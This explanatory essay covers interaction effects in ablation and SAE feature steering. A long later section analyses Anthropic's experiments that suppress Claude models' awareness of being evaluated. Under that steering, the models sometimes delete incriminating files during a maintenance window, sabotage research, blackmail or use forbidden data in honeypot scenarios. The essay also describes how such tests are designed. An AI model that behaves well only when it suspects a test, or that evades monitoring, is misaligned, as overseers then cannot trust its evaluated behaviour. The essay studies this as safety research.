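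Two tests interact when their combined effect differs from a linear combination of their separate effects, according to *interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023). In an example from Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, one test changes an ad's text from black to red, and another changes its background from gray to red. Either change might help on its own, but users who get both can't read the ad.

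Companies can prevent interactions by giving conflicting tests different users. They often sort tests into layers, so that tests in the same layer never share a user and tests in different layers assign users independently. They can also run tests one after another. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) points out that these arrangements take coordination and can slow testing down. A factorial design deliberately combines the changes so that the company can estimate the interaction directly. With two changes, a quarter of the users get neither, a quarter get only the first, a quarter get only the second, and a quarter get both.

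Microsoft found interactions to be rare. It compared every pair of tests that ran on one chosen day in each of four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For each metric, it checked whether one test's effect differed between the groups of the other test. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, three products showed no interactions. In the fourth, about 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric showed an interaction, and none of those had significant effects in opposite directions. Microsoft had not isolated the tests from one another, so isolation can't explain the result. It could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other, but these would rarely change a decision to ship. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) also describes interactions on online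 platforms as rare, and more often the result of bugs.

### Where interference arises in a steered model

Separate prompts don't affect each other, so steering researchers don't need cluster randomization. Their problems arise inside a single run:

- *Between features.* Removing one feature can change how much another matters.
- *Across tokens and turns.* Each token the model writes becomes part of its input. If steering makes a reply begin with "I can't", the model may go on to refuse even if the researchers switch the steering off at that point. In a conversation, earlier steered answers stay in the context, so a later turn without steering is not an unsteered baseline.
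- *Between layers.* A push at layer 10 changes what layer 20 receives, so the effect of steering at both layers need not be the sum of the two effects.
- *Onto other behaviors.* A feature chosen for one behavior can change others.

Steering in one turn can affect later turns, just as version A's effects can last into version B's hour in an experiment that alternates versions hourly. Researchers can avoid this carryover by restarting each condition from the same saved conversation. Steering the user's question as well as the answer can also cause problems. Anthropic did this in its 2024 study and warned that it may have changed how the model processed the question.

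*Detecting interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) notes that two A/B tests can interact only if they share users, so testers can rule out many interactions in advance. This mostly doesn't work for a model's features, because they all act within the same run.

### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, that can each do the same job. Researchers measure its accuracy in all four conditions:

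| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 90% | 89% |
| A ablated | 88% | 40% |

The interaction is the accuracy with both ablated, minus the two accuracies with one ablated, plus the accuracy with neither:

40 − 88 − 89 + 90 = −47 points

Ablating both parts lowers accuracy by 50 points, whereas adding their separate effects predicts a drop of only 3 points, to 87%. A researcher who ablated one part at a time would rank both near the bottom in importance. Adding the effects as log-odds also predicts about 87%, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the discrepancy.

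Ablating A lowers accuracy by 2 points if B is intact and by 49 points if B is ablated too. If these were two overlapping A/B tests, each treating half of the users, the company would estimate A's effect as the average, −25.5 points, which isn't A's effect either with or without B. Hosseini criticizes overlapping tests in general because their estimates may not correspond to any combination a company could launch.

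*Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Stein and colleagues, 2022) proposes using Shapley values to divide a joint effect between experimenters. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. Here A's share of the damage is (2 + 49) / 2 = 25.5 points and B's is (1 + 48) / 2 = 24.5, which add up to 50. This divides the damage fairly, but it hides the fact that either part is enough on its own to prevent most of it.

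Factorial designs work better for steering experiments than for website A/B tests. An A/B test of two changes has to split its users among four conditions, which makes the standard error of the interaction twice that of either change's average effect. Steering researchers can run every prompt under all four conditions and calculate the interaction for each prompt.

### Compensation after ablation

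Real models also compensate for ablations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's most probable token. They compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit while all other layers' outputs stay fixed.
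- The total effect is how much the logit actually changes after the ablation, when later layers can respond.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the most probable token also lowered it less. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer directly added 1 to the logit, ablating it would therefore make it seem to add only about 0.3.

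*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invented one. In the task, GPT-2 small should end a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Three attention heads help write the correct name, and its logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Ablating all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

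So an ablation with no effect doesn't show that a part is irrelevant. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result. A fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same single-ablation effects, so no score calculated from those measurements can tell them apart. Their method therefore compares each part's importance before and after the removal of the main heads:

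score = (size of the part's effect with the main heads removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead lowered the figure to 40%, so the method detects backups for particular heads, not just heads that matter more in any damaged model. Researchers have to know which main heads to remove before they can use the method.

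Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups don't switch on after an ablation. On their account, these parts already oppose the main part in the normal model, and ablation merely reduces their opposition. They tested this in four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (a dose of *λ* = 1) through no signal (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). They then measured how much each later part supported the correct verdict:

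*E*(*λ*) = own contribution + *γλ*

A part with a negative *γ* supports the verdict more as the core signal weakens. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal was lost would instead produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two other doses fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. They also chose the parts for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so negative slopes may be less common among other parts.

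Both accounts imply interactions, since a part's effect depends on the state of the core neurons. The dose scale also helps to explain why ablation methods can disagree. If *a* is the neuron's normal activation and *m* is the midpoint between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, setting the neuron to *v* gives a dose of

*λ* = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so *m* is 4. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the signal from both. Zero-ablation gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses its signal and doubles it. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which doubles its signal instead of removing it.

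### Half a billion pairs

Researchers can't test every pair of features. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. At 1,000 runs a second and 100 prompts per pair, the double ablations alone would take 1.7 years. If no features interacted, a 5% threshold would produce about 27 million significant results. A search of pairs could also miss effects that appear only when three features change together, and there are nearly 6 trillion sets of three.

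Researchers who already have one important feature can narrow the search by ablating it together with each of the others, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. For features, this takes 32,767 double ablations instead of 537 million. If the text is fixed and the features come from the same layer, researchers can also skip pairs that are never both active on the same prompt, because zero-ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. These pairs are the closest equivalent to A/B tests that share no users.

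Researchers can also test many interactions at once. *K-Anonymous A/B Testing* (2025) compares a regression with only the separate effects of two tests to one that adds every interaction between their variants. A single F-test then shows whether the interactions improve the fit. Steering researchers could similarly ablate a whole group of features, compare the result with the sum of the features' individual effects, and divide the group only if the two differ. This could miss interactions that cancel because they have opposite signs.

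### The steering-grid study

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined what happens when several features change at once. They tested three ways of steering (one feature, three features together and random directions), each at a range of strengths, in three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The three features chosen in Qwen3-1.7B, labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder, were more active when the model answered introspective questions than when it gave practical instructions. The test used three introspective prompts, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and three practical ones, which asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tire.

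Suppressing any one of the three features at a strength of −500 left the practical answers intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength produced recipes with the right layout and invented codes in place of content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". A detector for such placeholders flagged 7 of 72 answers.

The joint push is also longer, though. The cosines between the three directions are −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, so the length of their sum is

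500 × √(3 + 2 × (−0.02 + 0.11 + 0.24)) ≈ 955

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with a single feature and with 50 random directions at −1,000, which disturbed the activations about as much. As another control, they suppressed five sets of three unrelated features.

| Steered with | Strength | Placeholders | Flagged for repetition | Word variety relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
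| The three features together | −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One of the three | −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five unrelated sets of three | −500 each | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The 95% intervals for the placeholder rate are 4.8–18.7% for the three features and 0.1–0.5% for random directions. All seven answers flagged under joint suppression contained real placeholders, while three of the six flagged under random directions contained ordinary expressions such as "fiscal year (FY)". But the detector searches for odd strings such as "Vc." followed by a number, so the researchers probably designed it around these outputs. The random directions and the unrelated sets caused more repetition. The results therefore show that suppressing the three features causes a distinctive kind of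 damage, but they don't show that it causes the most damage.

The seven answers are also unevenly spread over the six prompts. Four of the 12 recipes contained placeholders, as did two of the 12 tire answers and one of the 12 answers to an introspective prompt, while the other three prompts had none. The published interval treats all 72 answers as independent. If we treat the six prompts as the sample, the average is still 9.7%, but its 95% interval runs from about −4% to 24%, so the evidence for prompts in general is weak. The evidence for the recipe prompt alone is strong, because 4 of 12 against 2 of 400 for random directions is very unlikely to be chance.

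The study is also less clear about whether the features interact than about whether they differ from random directions. For two small pushes, the effect that neither push would have alone is approximately

interaction ≈ *c*₁*c*₂ (*v*₁ᵀ*Hv*₂)

where *H* contains the second derivatives of the outcome. Doubling both strengths roughly doubles the separate effects but quadruples the interaction. Pushing twice as far along a single direction can also have more than twice the effect, for the same reason. To show that the combination matters, researchers have to compare it with one feature pushed equally far.

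In Qwen, that comparison is 7 of 72 against 1 of 90. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is valid only if the answers are independent. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint suppression made 5 of 24 practical answers repetitive, compared with 3 of 24 for one feature pushed equally far and none of 120 for random directions. The length of the push may therefore explain most of the joint effect there. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying three features together at +200 made 58% of the practical answers repetitive, while amplifying one feature at +200 made none. Amplifying that one feature at +400, slightly further than the joint push, made 39% repetitive.

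Repetition detectors missed much of the damage. The study's standard detector flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, a word that occurs six times in a row or a run of 21 identical characters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features together, it flagged none of the practical answers, although their word variety had fallen to 35% of normal and all of them repeated phrases or used too few different words. The detector also passed answers produced while steering another feature that consisted of strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". Measuring how improbable the text was under the unsteered model didn't help, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

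### Effects on untargeted behaviors

An intervention can also change behaviors it was not meant to affect. In Gemma, suppressing a feature at −200 that was labeled as an AI self-disclaimer lowered the disclaimer rate on introspective prompts from 97% to 61%. It also raised the share of answers written mainly in the first person plural ("we") from 6% to 100%. The answers were about as varied as normal, so a check for degraded text would not reveal this change.

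Anthropic's 2024 study was an early systematic measurement of how steering 29 features affects 11 kinds of bias. Raising the strength of a feature for gender-bias awareness from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. A surprising effect could appear in any of the 319 combinations of feature and bias, and about 16 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

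Some of the spillover may come from opinions that the model associates with each other. Durmus (2024) reports in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* that when an ordinary prompt told the model that it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when the prompt told it to generally support abortion rights. The pattern isn't simple, because a prompt for strong support of abortion rights gave 41%. But it shows that ordinary prompts can also cause side effects of this kind.

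A single overall score can hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Goyal and Daumé divide the necessary checks into three kinds: whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves related behaviors, and whether those related behaviors persist when the kind of prompt changes. The usual guardrail metrics mostly cover unrelated abilities. Researchers who steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests also need to check that it still refuses harmful ones.

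Side effects don't necessarily mean that features interact. If feature A makes answers two sentences longer, feature B makes them three sentences longer and both together make them five sentences longer, both features affect length but there is no interaction. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found this combination of widespread side effects and almost no interaction. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and steered SAE features in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they calculated

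selectivity = (change in the target concept) / (sum of the changes in unrelated concepts)

ignoring the direction of the changes. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, depending on the model and the SAE. At 0.25, the changes in unrelated concepts add up to four times the change in the target. Yet when Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.93 to 1.00.

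This doesn't contradict the steering-grid study, which measured a different outcome. Mueller and colleagues measured concepts with linear probes on the model's final layer. Anything steering adds at a middle layer stays in the residual stream, so a linear probe can pick up much of it in proportion to the amount added. Generated text can change abruptly, because a small shift in probabilities may change one word and then everything after it. Researchers who find that effects add up inside the model still need to test the combined interventions on generated text.

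### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring the side effects of every feature takes a lot of compute. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether easily computed statistics could identify well-behaved features in advance. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured their stability and collateral. Stability was how consistently a feature changed the next-token logits in the same direction across contexts. Collateral was the number of later SAE features that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

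The predictors included how close a feature's direction was to those of other features, how often it was active together with them, and how strongly it pointed toward particular output tokens. Duan trained a regression on some features, used it to rank others, and steered the ones at either end of the ranking on new text:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy | Significant difference |
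|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 | Collateral |

The ranking helped somewhat in every model, but most of the differences are small, and they compare the top of the ranking with the bottom. In GPT-2, features predicted to be clean scored only 0.03 higher in stability than randomly chosen ones. Collateral also includes changes inside the model, which may not affect the text.

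The best single predictor of side effects was how crowded a feature's surroundings were in GPT-2, and how strongly the feature was linked to output tokens in Llama. When Duan replaced Llama's SAE with one that had four times as many features, the statistics still predicted side effects, but the ranking no longer reliably selected features with fewer of them. Researchers therefore have to validate such a ranking again for each new SAE before using it.

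## An example from safety testing: suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

AI companies test their models for misconduct in staged scenarios, for example by giving a model the chance to delete evidence against itself. A model that recognizes the scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with that model, uses steering to estimate how much the model's good behavior depended on evaluation awareness.

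### The experiment

The main test set consisted of 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity for misconduct. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan may soon uncover its wrongdoing, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a log entry. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in over 80% of the honeypots that it was being tested, and it took a misaligned action in none of them.

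Anthropic then steered against 14 directions, one at a time:

- Four were SAE features that had become more active on misconduct tests between an early version of the model and the final one. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were SAE features for related ideas, such as fantasy or living in a simulation. The researchers found them by ad hoc methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned being tested.
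- Four were differences in activations between two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

The researchers subtracted each direction at every token position and generated the answers at temperature 0. For SAE features, the subtracted vectors all had the same length, set relative to the typical size of the activations. The prompt-pair directions shared a multiplier but differed in length. The researchers tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without much garbled text, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. As a control, they steered against ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length as for the other SAE features.

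All 14 directions significantly reduced mentions of testing. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of honeypots, with most of the other rates at zero or between 1% and 5%. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 avoids misconduct partly because of evaluation awareness, but that even under the most effective steering it misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%.

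The written results give these rates without intervals, but readers can estimate them. If 8 of 100 honeypots ended in misconduct, the 95% interval for honeypots of this kind runs from about 4% to 15%. Since steering changed eight outcomes for the worse and none for the better, an exact paired test gives *p* = 2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.008. With only five changes, all for the worse, *p* would be about 0.06. So the strongest direction clearly differs from no steering, but a direction with a rate of 1–5%, tested by itself, does not clearly differ.

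### Steering a direction or changing a belief

The experiment estimates how much the rate of misaligned actions on synthetic honeypots changes when one direction is subtracted at one strength. But Anthropic wanted to know how the model would act in these situations if it believed they were real. The experiment measures that only if the steering removes the model's recognition of the test and changes nothing else that affects misconduct. As with other beliefs, nobody knows exactly which change in the activations would do that.

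The type of intervention widens the gap. An SAE feature's activation is never below zero, but Anthropic subtracted the same vector at every token, including those where the feature was already inactive. The steered activations may therefore be unlike any that occur when evaluation awareness is absent. Ablating the features would have been closer to removing only the activation that was present.

Anthropic looked for evidence that the model uses these features when it isn't steered. The researchers sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the early version of the model, which mentioned testing less often and sometimes misbehaved. Among answers that did not mention testing, the activations of the four features from the first group predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Activations on the prompt alone predicted it even less well. This correlation connects the features to ordinary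 behavior, but it can't show how much misconduct they prevent. Copying a feature's natural value from one prompt to another, as Che and Li did for abstention, would be a more direct test.

### What ten random features can rule out

The random features are one of the best parts of the design, but there are only ten. If none of the ten causes misconduct, up to 26% of all such features could still do so, at 95% confidence. A single direction that has a larger effect than all ten still has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

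The comparison is even weaker for the best direction. If the 14 chosen directions were no different from the ten random ones, a chosen direction would still have the highest rate 58% of the time (14/24). The whole group gives better evidence. If five of the 24 directions caused misconduct, all five would be among the chosen 14 by chance about 4.7% of the time. This assumes that the directions are independent, which they probably aren't, because several of them concern fiction.

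The controls were also matched by length rather than by how much they disturbed the output, and Luo and colleagues showed that this can make controls too weak. The prompt-pair directions had different lengths, so the random features weren't matched to them even by length.

Some features in Anthropic's data could serve as a stricter control. The ten features whose activation on the honeypots rose most during training included ones for document formatting, word fragments, JavaScript code and prompt injection attempts (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). Steering against these would test whether misconduct results from suppressing awareness in particular or from suppressing any feature that became more active on the honeypots.

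### Mentions of testing as a measure of awareness

The feature for fake or suspicious content promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Subtracting it makes those words less likely whether or not the model still recognizes the test. If the model then mentions testing less often, that is weak evidence that it recognizes tests less often. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the directions may affect what the model writes about tests more than its internal recognition of them.

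The number of mentions also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored the same answers twice with the same judge model. The first set of instructions defined each score from 0 to 3 and counted only text tied to being evaluated or observed. The second used a scale from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends. For the reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3 7B, the judge flagged 3% of answers under the first set and 58% under the second. Agreement between the two beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at most 0.09 for any model. Most of the extra answers flagged under the looser instructions concerned a role the model had been told to play. Of 80 such answers the researchers read, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

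Misaligned actions are easier to measure, because a command to delete a file is either in the transcript or not. But excluding garbled transcripts can mean that each steering direction is scored on a different set of honeypots, so the number excluded for each direction should be reported next to its misconduct rate.

### Fourteen directions and a tuned strength

Anthropic reported results for all 14 directions, which is much better than showing only the one that worked. The winner's curse may still inflate the highest rate. If every direction had a true misconduct rate of 4%, the highest of 14 independent estimates from 100 honeypots each would average about 7.6%. Running the strongest directions on new honeypots would show how much of the 8–9% comes from selecting the highest results.

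Tuning the strength for visible effects adds to this bias if the researchers tuned it on the same honeypots. Anthropic limited the bias by using one strength for all the SAE features instead of picking the best one for each. It steered the random features at that strength too, but didn't tune it to maximize their effects. Plotting the misconduct rate at several strengths would show whether misconduct rises gradually or appears only just before the text breaks down. Anthropic called for more systematic ways to choose the strength and to detect degraded text.

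An inflated maximum favors one of Anthropic's conclusions by making evaluation awareness look more important, but works against the other by making the steered model look worse relative to Sonnet 4. The honeypot results also can't establish which model misbehaves more, because the difference between 8–9% and 11% is 2 or 3 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the two rates as independent. In addition, Sonnet 4 ran without steering. If evaluation awareness restrains Sonnet 4 too, a fair comparison would suppress it in both models.

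### Results on other scenarios

Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios, one about sabotaging research and one about financial crimes:

| Scenarios | Mentions of testing, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

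On the sabotage prompts, "a few percent" means one or a few prompts out of 50. Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, so the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than its predecessor is well supported on these prompts. In the table, the sabotage prompts had the most mentions of testing but a smaller rise in misconduct, so the effect of steering doesn't simply follow how often the model mentions testing. Anthropic described the effect as highly dependent on the dataset and took the zero for financial crimes as a sign that the model's good behavior is partly genuine.

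In another experiment, a second AI model simulated the users and environment in longer conversations and scored Sonnet 4.5's behavior. With 50 starting instructions and weaker steering, several directions reduced mentions of testing and increased concerning behavior. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. Sonnet 4.5 went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios more often, but did not pursue harmful goals unprompted more often.

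Steering had a stronger effect on the early version of Sonnet 4.5. Steering with almost any of the directions eliminated its mentions of testing, and on the honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model's behavior in ways that do not depend on awareness. This is plausible, but the final version might also represent its awareness in ways that the 14 directions capture less well.

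### Less awareness or less caution?

Steering can increase misconduct through off-target effects, without changing whether the model recognizes a test. For example, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content might make the model worse at noticing fraud, and so more likely to take part in it, even if the model never considered that the situation might be staged.

One transcript counts against this explanation. With that feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on user data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the data policy, so it had noticed the problem. The financial crimes result also counts against a general loss of scruples, because misconduct stayed at zero in scenarios where the model rarely mentioned testing anyway. That evidence is limited, since a small loss of scruples might not produce misconduct in those scenarios.

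In the maintenance-window scenario, steering away from "testing" and toward "conversation" made the model delete the files, although its unsteered answer had not mentioned a test. Anthropic saw this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for misconduct in the unsteered model. Anthropic therefore also considered that steering might have damaged the model's reasoning, or put it into a mode of taking every available action without weighing the ethics. Testing the model's reasoning at the same steering strength would help separate these explanations. Removing garbled transcripts does not help, because a model can reason badly and still write fluently.

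### Later Claude models

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a more consistent design for its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers took all the directions from the middle layer and used the same steering strength in every test, 0.25 times the average length of the activations. This was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or strange output negligible. Choosing the strength by output quality instead of by the size of the effect removes one source of exaggeration. They also built one direction from many pairs of prompts instead of a single pair, and tested the model on more kinds of misconduct.

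In the long simulated conversations, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misconduct, but suppressing random features also increased it, though by less. Anthropic concluded that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from pushing the model into an unusual state. On the tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users, some awareness directions made the model behave worse and others better, and random features sometimes caused changes just as large. The tests of research sabotage and of framing someone for crimes showed no change. Blackmail rose slightly under some of the awareness directions but not under random features.

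The researchers also ran multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, to check whether Opus 4.5 was hiding dangerous knowledge. Steering against awareness or refusal had no significant effect on its score. This result also serves as a guardrail check, since it suggests that steering at this strength did not seriously damage the model's knowledge or reasoning.

Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness influences Opus 4.5's behavior noticeably less than it did Sonnet 4.5's. A real difference is plausible, because Anthropic had removed training data that it suspected of encouraging awareness, including all honeypot-like scenarios. But the steering directions, strengths and tests had also changed, and Anthropic cautioned that the results are not directly comparable. Testing both models with the new design would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

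By June 2026, Anthropic had used a check without steering, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls lightweight. Researchers measured activations along three awareness-related directions and asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both measures separated fully simulated scenarios from real coding sessions. The activations did not distinguish real sessions from tests built out of them, and the model's ratings did not distinguish real sessions from invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. These results show which tests look realistic to the model, but they don't estimate how it would behave if it stopped suspecting a test.

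### Evidence from open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can run similar experiments on models whose weights are public. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used it to steer four models. Steering toward evaluation raised the average judge score, on the 0-to-3 scale, by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already below 0.1 without steering.

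These results show that steering along such directions can influence what a model writes about tests, but the researchers did not measure refusal or misconduct. They also took each peak from a search over layers and steering strengths, and they did not steer with random directions as a control. Without steering, a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention testing. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and a random direction predicted these mentions as well or better in four of the six models examined this way.

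Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured awareness and refusal separately. They began with a steering experiment much like Anthropic's on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They also tried a more targeted intervention on neurons, the individual units inside the model's layers. They ranked 1.8 million neurons by how differently they activated in sentences that mention testing and in the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed the top-ranked ones at their average value from the other sentences, which is a form of mean-ablation. These are the results on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use tools:

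| Intervention | Mentions of testing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| Steering against awareness | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| Fixing 10,000 neurons | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Steering clearly reduced refusal, but the fall in mentions of a test could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Fixing the neurons reduced refusal by about the same amount and nearly eliminated the mentions. When Feng and colleagues fixed only the top 1,000 neurons, mentions fell significantly but refusal hardly changed. So refusal doesn't simply follow how often the model mentions a test.

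They confirmed this on SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests, using only cases where the model didn't mention a test before or after the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the neurons also affect refusal directly. They estimated a refusal direction in each layer from the difference in activations between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. If *Δ* is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and *r* is the refusal direction with length one, they applied

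*Δ* − (*Δ*·*r*)*r*

in place of *Δ*. This leaves the layer's output along *r* as it was and keeps the rest of the change. Mentions of testing stayed low, but about half of the lost refusal came back. The share that came back measures the direct effect on refusal. They split the remainder according to whether the model had mentioned testing without the intervention:

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal | Share through the refusal direction | Share from cases that mentioned testing | Share from all other cases |
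|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 51% (0 to 97) | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 57% (35 to 83) | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 48% (31 to 64) | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The last column is an upper limit on the role of unspoken awareness in those cases, because it also includes any other internal change. The split could also be wrong in the other direction, because the prompts that the model refuses may be the ones that look most like tests, so the refusal direction could contain some awareness.

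Anthropic had considered whether its directions for Claude might similarly combine awareness with ethical behavior. It thought this less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features do not appear to encode ethics. The QwQ-32B result weakens that argument, because Feng and colleagues also selected their neurons for awareness, and those neurons directly affected refusal even though only 3 of the 147 sentences used explicitly mentioned refusing.

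The shares in the table can't be transferred to Claude, because they come from a different model, QwQ-32B, and concern refusing harmful requests rather than resisting a chance to delete evidence. But Anthropic could apply the same method to Claude. It could estimate a direction that separates honeypot runs with misconduct from runs without it, using the early version of Sonnet 4.5, which produced both. It could then suppress evaluation awareness while holding that direction fixed, and see how much of the 8–9% remains.
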